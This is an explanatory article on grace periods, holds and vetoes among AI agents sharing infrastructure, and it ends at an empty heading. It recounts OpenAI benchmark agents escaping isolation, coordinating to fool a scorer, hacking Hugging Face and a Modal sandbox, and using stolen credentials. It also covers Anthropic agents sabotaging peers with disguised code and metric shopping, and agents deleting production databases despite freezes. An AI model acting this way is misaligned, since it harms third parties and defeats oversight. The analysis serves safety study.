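# Grace periods and veto rights among autonomous agents that share infrastructure

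## What grace periods and veto rights are

A grace period is the time between announcing an action and taking it, during which others can object. A veto is an objection that, under the rules in force, stops the action. Together they make a simple safeguard for AI systems that can change the same files, servers or accounts. A system announces a change before making it, waits, and drops the plan if anyone objects. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents invented rules of this kind for themselves while attacking the AI platform Hugging Face.

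### Agents, peers and shared infrastructure

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act over many steps with little or no human direction. The tools are mostly ordinary software, such as a command line, a file editor or a network service. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with chatbots, which deal only with their users. An agent acts directly on something outside the conversation, such as a flight booking website.

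Shared infrastructure means the files, caches, servers, accounts or networks that more than one agent can change. A peer is another agent that uses the same infrastructure and has no authority over the first except what the rules give it. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a typical pair. Two engineers, Alice and Bob, each run a coding agent with full editing rights on the repository that holds a program's source code. Alice's agent plans to fix a bug in how login tokens expire, Bob's agent plans to remove duplicated login code, and both plans touch the same two files. Neither agent reports to the other, and neither engineer can give orders to the other's agent. With luck, the version-control software flags the conflict. Otherwise, one agent may silently overwrite the other's work. In what Qian and colleagues consider the worst case, the two changes may combine into code that looks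 plausible but contradicts itself.

Agents can do this kind of damage without touching the same file. *Relic* (Du, Zhu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one agent changes a shared interface, the agreed way for one part of a program to call another, while a second agent updates a component that still relies on the old interface. Both agents make progress, but the combined program breaks.

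*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much of the trouble comes from shared objects. The study let three commercial coding agents split programming tasks among parallel sub-agents, and records of all 1,062 such runs showed 804 coordination failures, spread across 650 runs. The largest class, 267 failures (33%), involved shared files and environments. In one run, two sub-agents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their own test data, and the first unknowingly carried on with the second's data. In another, a sub-agent replaced the machine's copy of Git, the program that records versions of code, and later commands in that run used the altered copy. These sub-agents worked under a main agent that could settle disputes, but Alice's and Bob's agents have no one above them to do that.

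Some shared objects have an owner, the agent or person that the others accept as responsible for the object. Agents then know whom to ask about it, but not which of their peers currently depend on it, and often the owner does not know either.

### The procedure, step by step

In its basic form the procedure has five steps:

1. The agent announces what it will change, why, and at what time, in a place that its peers read.
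2. It waits, and leaves the object alone until the grace period has run out.
3. It receives objections and checks which of them count as vetoes under the rules.
4. It acts if the rules allow the action, and stops if they do not.
5. It reports what it did or did not do, so that its peers know the present state of the object.

In an invented example, three agents, A, B and C, work on one server and share a 400-gigabyte build cache, which stores compiled parts of programs so that the server doesn't have to compile them again every time. A's job will soon fail for lack of disk space, so A wants to delete the cache. B may be using it to compile a new release. C needs one library in the cache for a test that evening, and nobody still has the compiler that produced it.

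A posts a message that gives the folder's exact path, the reason for deleting it, and a deletion time thirty minutes away, and asks anyone who needs the cache to reply. A then turns to other work. After ten minutes B reads the message, finds that its build is reading from the cache, and posts a veto that explains this and says when the build should end. A leaves the cache alone and reports that it is still there. The disk is still filling up, so A must find space elsewhere or announce the deletion again once B has finished.

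B could also have asked for a hold, which is a request or order that nobody change a shared object until the hold is lifted. B's veto stops one deletion by one agent, while a hold on the cache would also cover a change that C was planning but had not announced.

Objections can go wrong in two ways. A false veto stops an action that would have done no harm. If B's build had already copied everything it needed, for example, B's objection delayed A unnecessarily. A missed objection occurs when no peer vetoes a harmful action in time. Suppose B has no build running, and C is in the middle of a long command and reads no messages for an hour. Thirty minutes pass without an answer. A then follows the silence rule, which determines whether an action goes ahead or is dropped when nobody answers. If A goes ahead, C loses its library.

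Some rule sets also include an override, which lets an action proceed despite a veto, a hold or an unfinished grace period. On this server, an override might let A delete the cache immediately when the disk is about to fill, because a full disk would stop all three agents.

The situation can change while an agent waits. B might start a new build in the twenty-ninth minute, having never seen A's message. If A acts on what it knew when it made the announcement, it can do harm even though nobody objected. *Right to History* (2026) deals with a related problem in a design for software that holds an agent's action until a human answers. When the human approves, the software rechecks the agent's status and permissions, because these may have changed in the meantime.

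### Locks, prior approval and undoing

While one program holds a lock on a shared object, no other program may write to it. *AgentRoom* (2026) applies this idea to a shared workspace for coding agents. Each agent claims the files it plans to create. If another agent already holds a file, the software rejects the new claim, and the agent that made it picks a different file. This keeps two agents from writing to the same file at once, but it would do little for the build cache. A could take the lock, delete everything and release the lock, and C would find an empty folder in the evening. A lock protects an agent only while that agent holds it, and C doesn't need the cache until later. Qian and colleagues similarly object that locks put actions in sequence but provide no standard way to announce a plan or dispute one.

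Two methods related to locking have the same limit. In many systems each agent works on its own copy of the repository and merges the results afterwards, which suits source code much better than a server or an account. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) instead puts all agents in one workspace and rejects a write when the writer's view of the files is out of date. This check would still allow A's deletion, since A may know exactly what is in the cache without knowing who needs it.

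Under prior approval, A may act only after someone gives permission. In one of the two modes of Qian and colleagues' protocol, an agent proposes a change, a coordinating program reviews it, and the agent may carry it out only after authorization. If nobody answers, A keeps waiting or gives up under prior approval, whereas a veto rule can let A proceed. If silence stops the action under a veto rule, however, A also needs an answer before it can act, which in practice is close to asking for permission.

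The remaining option is to act first and repair the damage later. In this mode, the other one that Qian and colleagues define, the agent makes the change, then declares it, and may have to compensate for any conflict found later. Chan and colleagues call the mechanisms for such repairs rollbacks, and give the example of banks voiding fraudulent payments. They also note that some actions are difficult to undo in practice, and that no rollback can reverse a physical injury.

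Agents that work with files can undo less than one might expect. Anthropic's kit for building agents has an undo feature that can return files to an earlier state, but it does not track changes made through shell commands, restore deleted folders, or cover remote and network files. The rewind function in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also cannot reverse file changes made by shell commands. An agent typically deletes a build cache with one shell command aimed at one folder, so neither feature would restore C's library.

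### Why irreversible actions are the main case

The value of waiting depends heavily on what undoing would cost. Let p be the chance that the action harms a peer, q the chance that a peer vetoes it in time if it would do harm, and w the cost of the wait. Let L be the loss if the damage stays, and U the cost of undoing it. Without a wait, the expected loss is p × min(L, U), because the agents will choose the cheaper of living with the damage and repairing it. With a wait it is w + p(1 − q) × min(L, U). Leaving false vetoes aside, the wait pays for itself when

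p × q × min(L, U) > w.

In an invented example, there is a 5% chance that somebody needs the cache, an 80% chance that this peer speaks up in time, and A loses thirty minutes of work by waiting. If A can restore the cache from a backup in ten minutes, waiting saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4 minutes, far less than A loses. If there is no backup and C would need forty hours to manage without the library, waiting saves an average of 96 minutes. The chance of harm is the same in both cases, and the results differ only because A can restore the cache in the first.

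Cloud providers already apply this reasoning to encryption keys. Deleting a key from the key management service of Amazon Web Services (AWS) almost always makes the data encrypted under it unrecoverable, so AWS imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, with 30 as the default. The key does not work during the wait, and customers can set an alarm for attempts to use it. They can cancel the deletion until the period ends. AWS suggests that customers who are unsure whether they still need a key disable it instead, which is reversible. The waiting period is a grace period without a veto in the strict sense. A failed attempt to use the key can reveal that somebody depends on it, but a person with the right permissions still has to cancel the deletion.

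### The choices every rule must make

Such a rule has to set the length of the wait. AWS measures it in days because the people who depend on a key may rarely use it. Agents can read and answer a message in seconds, but an agent that is busy with a long command, as C is, may not check its messages for an hour.

The rule must also specify who may raise an objection: any peer, only peers that have registered a use of the object, or only the object's owner. The right to object doesn't have to include the power to settle the dispute. In Qian and colleagues' protocol, any participant in a conflict can dispute the other's position, but at first only an owner or a designated arbiter can resolve the conflict. After escalation, only the arbiter or whoever received the escalated case can resolve it.

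Systems also differ in what happens when nobody answers. AWS deletes the key on schedule unless someone cancels. In *Right to History*, the software treats an action as rejected if the human has not answered within a configured time limit. Under the AWS rule, C loses its library if it fails to answer. If silence counts as rejection, A's job can fail because the disk is full and its peers were too busy to answer, even if none of them needed the cache.

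Whether an objection is binding depends partly on its content. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) counts only objections that name a concrete technical issue others can check, and ignores those that merely state a preference. One valid objection blocks a proposal until the objector withdraws it or acknowledges a documented rebuttal. B's message about its running build would qualify, unlike a simple "please don't".

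The other part is whether anything compels the agent to obey. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Under it, Claude need not follow instructions from agents that are not its principals, meaning the parties on whose behalf it acts. If A were a Claude model, it would therefore treat B's veto as information to weigh, unless the company that deployed A had told it to treat such vetoes as final. Software can also enforce a rule directly. In *AgentRoom*, software rejects conflicting claims, but the rest of the procedure is advice in the agents' instructions, and agents typically depart from that advice when a teammate stalls.

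Finally, the rule needs a way out of deadlock, since B may refuse to lift its veto while A's disk fills. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, the proposal fails if no round of discussion leads to acceptance within a fixed limit. Qian and colleagues let participants escalate the conflict to an arbiter. If no decision arrives in time, their software freezes the contested objects and rejects new changes to them. Freezing the build cache would keep it safe for B and C but leave A without its disk space.

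## How agents used holds and vetoes in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they all installed software from the same internal package store. On the evening of July 8, one agent discovered that it could create folders there whose names other agents could read, and it used a folder name to ask for help. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had joined this unsanctioned message board by the end of July 13. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

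Most of the joint work on the board was an attempt to cheat. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the specified weakness, and agents stuck with such a task looked for a general way to fool the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. The agents' shared objects, and the rules they made to protect them, therefore mostly served a purpose that the agents' own reasoning often described as out of scope.

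### A message board without enforcement

As the projects grew, agents began to name owners for shared objects and to post messages marked HOLD, STOP or VETO. They developed these conventions themselves, although one researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included working with other agents in certain cases. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, compares the board with how people organise themselves in disasters. He finds temporary delegation and accepted coordination on the board, but no evidence of enforceable command or control over resources. A HOLD was only a folder name, so an agent that could write to a file before a peer posted one could still write to it afterwards.

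The board was also a poor place to wait for objections. An agent saw a message only when it, or a script it had written, listed the folders. According to one agent, the top-level listing had reached 14 megabytes by the evening of July 9. Anyone could post under any name, which some agents tried to fix on July 13 by signing their messages cryptographically.

Agents also lost their memory when their containers, the closed environments they ran in, were reset. An agent went back to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that saw its own messages and did not remember sending them. Such an agent could forget a hold it had placed or promised to respect. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. If they had left any holds on the board, nobody remained to lift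 them.

### How METR and Redwood investigated

Nearly everything known about how these conventions worked comes from one investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI models independently of their developers, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and roughly 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works out what to do next. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and from this estimated that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity on the board from July 7 to 13.

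The evidence is therefore weakened less by missing data than by how the transcripts were read. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), so the three investigators, who had six days, gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They selected and summarised many of the anecdotes, and the investigators could not always read enough of a transcript to confirm what had happened. Wijk and colleagues found that the analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and worry that this makes the coordination on the board look more impressive than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. Almost all the others ran on a single research model that OpenAI did not intend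 to release, so the episodes show the behaviour of two models from one company.

OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators state that, apart from cases they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from chains of thought. They paraphrased the rest in curly braces, with angle brackets around any part whose meaning they were unsure of. Several of the most important lines about holds and vetoes are paraphrases, and the agents' exact wording is unpublished.

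Wijk and colleagues sorted messages by their opening words and classed 3,810 of those sent from July 7 to 13 as coordination, about 6% of the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files. The class covers messages that begin with HOLD, CANCEL, STOP or VETO, but also messages that assign or claim a task, propose a plan, confirm a result or announce a start. The investigators give no separate figure for any of these, so the count does not show how many vetoes there were. The class also leaves out some holds, since an agent could open a message with something else and declare its hold at the end. Analysis agents wrote most of the search patterns, and the investigators did not inspect each one in detail.

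### A countdown for an absent owner

One team of agents had built an easier version of the program they had to attack and had put it in the package store's shared cache. They hoped the real target would restart and load their version instead. The team referred to its members by letters, but these are not the invented agents A, B and C from the build-cache example. Agent B owned the file, and under the team's single-writer rule only B was supposed to change it.

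The file vanished from the cache, and B did not respond. Agent D seems to have had its own copy, which it could have uploaded immediately. Instead it tested the copy and considered contacting two other team members. In reasoning quoted by Wijk and colleagues, D asked, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It noted that the team had wanted to wait but that the consensus was to go ahead. It then looked for a precedent and found that agent C had once waited a certain time before restoring an approved file in an emergency. D decided to do the same and to announce a countdown.

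The published account does not give the length of C's wait or D's countdown. Anyone who read the board could object, including the other members of the team, and B had the strongest claim to do so. No veto came, and D uploaded its copy. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and added "I_HOLD_writes_monitorTarget", which probably means B would now leave the file alone and watch the target.

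None of the other published episodes shows a grace period used with this much care, but it is unclear what the countdown achieved. Nobody used it to object, B came back only after the upload, and B's thanks suggest that an immediate upload would have done no harm either. The wait also had a drawback, because under the team's own plan a target that restarted during it would have found nothing to load. D's caution would have helped if, for instance, B had removed the file on purpose and had said so before the countdown ended.

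### Forty seconds for a veto

Another agent posted a proposal that Wijk and colleagues describe as higher-stakes, and said it would go ahead unless another agent vetoed it within about 40 seconds. Any agent on the board could object, and none did. The investigators paraphrase the agent as noting that a peer had acknowledged something called "legacy" and that there was no veto, and so it proceeded. They could not tell what the task was and do not report the outcome.

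The silence is almost no evidence of whether anybody would have objected. The board's members together sent an average of about six non-file messages every 40 seconds over the board's life up to July 13, so a timely veto would have had to be among the next six or so messages on any subject. The chance of one, q in the earlier inequality, was therefore close to zero, and the wait was worth very little however much was at stake.

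The 40-second figure may be rough. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times. In a test of their method, the median error was 12 seconds, and about one estimate in ten was off by a minute or more. If the figure comes from these estimates rather than from the wording of the proposal, the real window could have been two minutes, which would still have been too short for a peer in the middle of a long command.

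### A hold that did not stop a write

One agent planned to run a job from a shared repository and posted a HOLD asking its peers to leave the repository alone. As far as the first agent could tell, another agent changed the contents anyway. The published account does not mention any announcement of the change, or any waiting period in which the first agent could have objected.

The agent noticed the change before the job ran. Wijk and colleagues quote it directly only for "Whoa critical" and "Did someone overwrite our repo". They paraphrase the rest of its response, which was that someone "reckless or malign" had made the change, that the job would now run the wrong thing, and that the agent had to restore the right contents as soon as possible and post a veto. The investigators do not report whether it did so in time.

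It is also unclear whether the other agent ignored the hold or never saw it. A more visible notice would help an agent that had missed the hold, but not one that had read and ignored it. The planned repair was also flawed, because the aggrieved agent meant to write to the repository and object at the same time, without first allowing a grace period. If the other agent also thought it was right, the two could have kept overwriting each other's work.

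Another agent kept to a hold. In the investigators' paraphrase, it observed that the owner had sent no update, many agents were violating the hold and the queue was probably overwhelmed, but that it could continue to abide by the rule. It then went to check a team's exact deadline. While it waited, the agents that broke the hold could proceed with their work.

### No hold, taken as permission

One agent obtained credentials for a cloud computing service, whose name OpenAI redacted. Before deciding what to do with the credentials, the agent considered the board's rules. Wijk and colleagues paraphrase it as reasoning that "there are no HOLDs" and that the board was not prohibiting using the credentials outside Hugging Face. It seems to have concluded that it was free to check what they gave access to, although the investigators mark this last step as uncertain.

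In the published excerpt, the agent does not announce a plan or wait, so its peers have no chance to object. The rightful holder of the credentials was not on the board and could not have objected anyway. The investigators do not report whether the agent later used the credentials.

The inference was bad even by the board's own standards. Peers place holds on things they know about and want to keep intact. They could hardly have placed one on credentials that one agent had only just obtained, and they had little reason to protect the owner's interests. The agent would have found no hold whether or not using the credentials was harmful.

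### Consent or veto on an email

The agents had taken over a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal. One agent realised that the sandbox gave access to email credentials, and it considered asking the owner of a non-public dataset for access by email. Its reasoning, quoted by Wijk and colleagues, shows doubt from the start. The email would be polite and explain the research, but "Direct emailing real researcher could be seen social engineering". Social engineering means getting access by manipulating people. The agent decided to put the question to its team, in a message containing the words "team_CONSENT_or_VETO".

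A peer with the handle 38148C vetoed the plan. According to the paraphrase of its reasoning, it thought the email was likely to be unwanted contact or social engineering. It also meant to advise the sender to get the data only through Hugging Face itself. The sender dropped the idea: "Clear VETO, do not email."

The account gives no length for the wait. Since the sender asked for consent as well as vetoes, it may have intended to wait until somebody answered, which would make this closer to prior approval than to a countdown. It is unknown what the sender would have done if nobody had replied.

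The veto kept a stranger from receiving an email sent from a hijacked machine, but it did not end the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues point out that the agents involved were using an exploited sandbox and were generally engaged in hacking. The vetoing agent's handle, 38148C, also belongs, with a lowercase c, to the agent that found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and posted them to the board. 38148C evidently objected to manipulating a person but not to using stolen access.

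### When agents followed the rules

D and the agent that wanted to send the email both had doubts before they asked anyone. Each could also see whom it might wrong, a teammate who owned a file in one case and a researcher outside the group in the other. The rules gave them a way to act on their doubts. The agent that allowed 40 seconds and the agent with the cloud credentials seem to have used the rules only to check that nothing formally prevented them from going ahead. This reading is based on short excerpts, two of them paraphrased, and the full transcripts might show more hesitation.

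D and the agent that allowed 40 seconds both treated silence as permission to go ahead, so the wording of the rule doesn't explain the difference between them. But D tested what it was about to upload and took the length of its countdown from an earlier case its team knew. If B or another teammate had been reading the board, D's announcement would have given them a fair chance to answer.

Self-interest probably helped in other cases. On July 9 one agent volunteered for an experiment that might crash its own run, announced it and never reported back. Its peers grew alarmed over the next ten minutes and eventually warned everyone not to repeat the test. Wijk and colleagues found that agents became much more cautious about such experiments afterwards. The warnings worked rather like a hold, but an agent that heeded them was protecting its own run. The hold on the repository protected someone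 else's job, and at least one agent did not comply with it.

Only in the email episode did one agent obey another's veto. No agent responded during D's countdown or the 40-second window. The agent whose repository had been changed resorted to a veto afterwards, and the agent with the credentials never asked. In the published evidence, agents invited objections more often than an objection stopped an action.

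The rules also protected rather narrow interests. D's countdown protected B's authority over a file that existed to deceive the scorer. The hold on the repository protected one agent's planned job. The proposal subject to the 40-second window is unknown, so we don't know what the window was supposed to protect. None of these rules gave Hugging Face, OpenAI or the people whose credentials the agents had found any say, and very few agents considered telling a human what was happening. Outsiders benefited only when an agent happened to object on their behalf, as 38148C did.

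### Why the episodes give no success rate

Wijk and colleagues judge that these conventions varied in effectiveness, but that in many cases agents seemed to follow them in reasonable ways. This is their impression from reading, not a measurement. The five episodes are too few to estimate a rate reliably. Agents used the rules sensibly in two of them (40%), the countdown and the email, but even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to about 85%.

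The examples are also far from random. For most of the behaviours they studied, the investigators had the analysis agents search every transcript and rate their findings for importance or interest. One of these searches covered team structures and coordination, the subject most relevant to holds and vetoes, but the investigators did not have time to read and use much of its output. Some of the examples of conflict between agents came from an open-ended search for interesting phenomena, and many of the claims from that search did not hold up to scrutiny.

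These methods could make the agents appear either more or less cooperative than they were. An analysis agent that sympathises with its subjects will tend to overstate how well they cooperated. A search for interesting incidents will find quarrels more easily than holds that everybody respected. Simon treats the documented behaviour as partial evidence with an uncertain direction of bias, which seems the right way to treat the five episodes too.

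Calculating a success rate would also require a total, such as the number of times an agent announced an action and invited objections, which the 3,810 coordination messages do not provide. The published account also omits the outcomes of three episodes: what the 40-second proposal led to, whether the agent restored its repository in time, and whether anyone used the cloud credentials. Missed objections are even harder to count, because that requires knowing which peers would have vetoed a harmful action if they had read the announcement in time.

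Existing data could supply part of the missing count. Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of the 100 messages in their random sample to the exact action that posted them. Someone with the same access could randomly sample messages with HOLD or VETO anywhere in the text, find out which agents had read each one, and check whether any of those agents later changed the object in question.

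## The harms a delay and an objection can prevent

Experiments and incidents outside the Hugging Face case give a better idea of which harms holds and vetoes could prevent. Agents that share infrastructure can damage each other's work because their instructions are incompatible, because one of them permanently deletes something, or because together they use up a resource they all need. A delay alone helps most against deletion. Incompatible instructions and an exhausted resource call for an objection or something stronger.

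### Agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment inspired by behaviour that the company had seen in real deployments. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model a virtual machine each and told each copy to rewrite a Python backend (the part of an application that runs on the server) in a different language. The backend was on a fourth machine, and no agent knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

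Agents running on every model quickly assumed that their peers were obstructing them on purpose, and sabotage followed. Agents disabled each other's user accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes, and deployed malicious code disguised as a peer's. One agent running on Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust backend identify itself as "typescript", so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would mistake it for that agent's own backend. Another, on Opus 4.8, gave its kill script a random, innocent-looking name to make it harder for the others to find and stop.

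Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, for instance by removing their administrator rights or blocking their remote logins. It counted a run as settled by passivity if all but one agent refused to keep taking part, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. These figures don't measure the damage done before the conflicts ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce.

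No rule in the experiment required an agent to announce a deployment, wait before making it, or stop when a peer objected, so the results cannot show how much such a rule would have helped. They suggest, however, that early announcements would have been useful. The agents that made peace had recognised that their peers were following conflicting orders and were not hostile. They removed their malicious code, explained the conflict in text files or in the notes attached to code changes, and asked for a human to intervene. If each agent had announced its first deployment and the instruction behind it, its peers would have known that their orders conflicted before anyone killed a process.

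Waiting alone would have changed little, since each agent would have had the same orders when the wait ended. A veto could have stopped the first deployment, but it could not have made the orders compatible. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026), a work-in-progress draft, uses the term hard contradiction for demands that no plan or order of execution can satisfy together. In its example, one demand requires the data rate of a mobile network cell to stay below 5 megabits per second and another requires more than 8. Orders to write one backend in three different languages conflict in much the same way. If every agent may veto, the backend stays in Python and all three agents fail at their task. That is better than malware on a production server, but somebody still has to choose a language. The remedies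 Janz and colleagues list are refusing the demand, returning it to whoever made it, or applying a priority rule.

Agents may also make their users' decisions for them. In several Mythos 5 episodes, agents held a contest to see which programming language produced the fastest application. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but still favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents conceded and so abandoned their users' instructions. A rule that sends vetoed actions to a human would have left that decision to the users.

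### Deletion of production data

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*. The system was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, in effect a hold on everything in production. The freeze failed in the same way as the hold on the repository in the Hugging Face incident.

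The website 80 Level quotes the agent as saying that Lemkin immediately objected with "No" and "Stop", but too late. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and this agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database. He recovered the data himself. If the agent's account is accurate, the right person objected at once, but the objection made no difference because the deletion had no waiting period.

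The second case occurred on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with a credential. To fix the problem, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume belonged to the live database. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that the deletion took about nine seconds and disrupted the business for 30 hours. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once its chief executive was in contact with Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS.

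Railway already had a delay, but not for the command that the agent used. A customer who deleted a volume in the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same command sent through Railway's API, its interface for software, deleted the volume immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, the customer antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* having deleted the wrong one of two volumes through the API. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that Railway would have queued a dashboard deletion and emailed a link to restore the volume.

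So people using the web page, who were the most likely to notice a mistake, had a grace period, while software had none. Within days, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (May 1, 2026) that deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours, citing the agent's deletion of a production database. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that the old command had extended the deletion to the backups and made them look unavailable to the customer. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well.

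Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, instead announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change the code. He did not mention a delay. According to Replit's current documentation, the company can recover a production database for seven days after a customer removes it, but the agent cannot modify that database. The delay therefore mainly protects customers from their own mistakes.

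*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev, describes a third case, from February 2026. Grigorev was setting up a new website with Claude Code. Against Claude's advice, he put it on the same AWS infrastructure as an online course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Both projects used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a file listing what it manages. That file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform started to build everything a second time. While the agent was removing the duplicates, Grigorev copied the old file across, and the agent started using it without his noticing. Terraform's list then included the whole course platform.

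The agent then announced that it would run Terraform's "destroy" command, because this was cleaner than removing the duplicates one by one. Grigorev found that logical and did not stop it. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of coursework, and its automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

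Here the agent did announce the action, and the person best placed to object read the announcement. He didn't object, because the message gave a method and a reason but didn't list what would be deleted. A list that included the course database would probably have led him to object. A delay of even an hour before the deletion became final would also have prevented the loss, since Grigorev checked the platform when the command finished and found it down. He has since stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. Claude Code can also ask its user before it takes certain actions, but as Nolan (2026) notes in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, some programmers let it make more decisions without asking, partly to save time.

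All three owners recovered their data. In the earlier notation, they had to undo the damage (U) but avoided the much larger permanent loss (L). None of them could have counted on this. Lemkin's agent had told him that recovery was impossible, and Crane and Grigorev depended on their hosts' copies, which they could not see.

### How AWS builds in the wait

AWS disables an encryption key at the start of the waiting period, so customers notice the effects of losing it while they can still cancel the deletion. But in the build-cache example, agent A left the cache in use for the full thirty minutes, so a peer could learn of the plan only by reading A's message.

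A program that tries to use a key during the waiting period before the key's deletion gets an error, which AWS records in a log. AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion* explains how a customer can filter the log for the words "is pending deletion" and get an email after a single match. The email names neither the key nor the attempted operation, so the recipient has to look these up in the log. AWS then advises the customer to cancel the deletion and reconsider. The program's failed attempt therefore serves as an objection, without the program having to read an announcement of the deletion or write a response.

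Someone may still need the key even if nobody has tried to use it for a month. AWS gives the example of an encrypted disk attached to a running server. The server's hardware keeps its own copy of the key that encrypts the data, so the disk can run for months or years without contacting the key service. It needs the original key again when the server restarts. If that happens after the waiting period, no alarm has gone off and the data on the disk are lost. With keys that come in pairs, anyone who has downloaded the public half can keep encrypting messages outside AWS without setting off an alarm, and nobody can decrypt those messages after the deletion.

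Since April 2026 AWS has also recorded when each key was last used. Customers can add a policy that blocks anyone from deleting or disabling a key used in, say, the past 365 days. This is close to an automatic veto, and it applies before the waiting period starts. It has the same weakness as the alarm, however, because a disk that has run without interruption for longer than the chosen period would not trigger it.

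### Agents that exhaust a common resource

In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they soon started background programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. It does not take many agents to produce that many requests, since 22 programs running at this rate would send about 2.4 million in an hour.

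A deletion is carried out by one agent at one moment, but here no single request did noticeable harm. If every agent had announced its background program and waited ten minutes, the same flood would have started ten minutes later. A veto could have helped, but only if the other agents knew how much the system could handle and how much they were already using. A program that sends 30 requests a second may look harmless when it is the first but should raise concern when it is the twentieth, so announcements would have to state a rate. They would also have to cover whole programs rather than individual requests, or the agents would have flooded their message board along with the queue.

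A rate limit would do more than a grace period and a veto, with less effort. If software had allowed each program one request a minute, the same programs would have sent about 1,300 requests in the same time, a reduction by a factor of 1,800. A rate limit also makes agents wait, but it spaces out their actions and doesn't depend on anyone objecting. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on such protocols, and adds that the forum's success would depend on how people instruct the agents and how inclined the model is to cooperate. A grace period and a veto would work well there for changes to the limit. An agent that wanted to send requests faster would announce the new rate, and peers that stood to lose their share could object.

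### What the objection adds to the delay

In the earlier inequality, q was the chance that a peer vetoes a harmful action in time. The deletion cases show that a wait can also prevent harm without a veto, because the person responsible notices the mistake and cancels. Let s be the chance of this, and v the chance that a peer vetoes the action if the person responsible has noticed nothing. The wait then prevents the harm with probability

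s + (1 − s) × v,

which takes the place of q.

For PocketOS, s would have been close to 1. The loss was obvious because some of the company's customers could not find the bookings of people who had come to collect a car. With a 48-hour delay, Crane could have restored the volume himself, and the interruption to the business would have been much shorter. If s is 0.95, even a peer that always objects in time adds only 5 percentage points. In the backend experiment, s was close to 0 because each agent was doing exactly what its user had asked and had no mistake to discover, so any protection would have had to come from v.

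A delay alone therefore suits errors that the person responsible would recognise. An objection adds knowledge or interests that this person, or the acting agent, lacks. In the build-cache example, only C knew that it needed the old library that evening. Making the cache unavailable at the start of the thirty-minute wait would not have revealed this, because C's test was still hours away when the wait ended.

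### Harms that neither can stop

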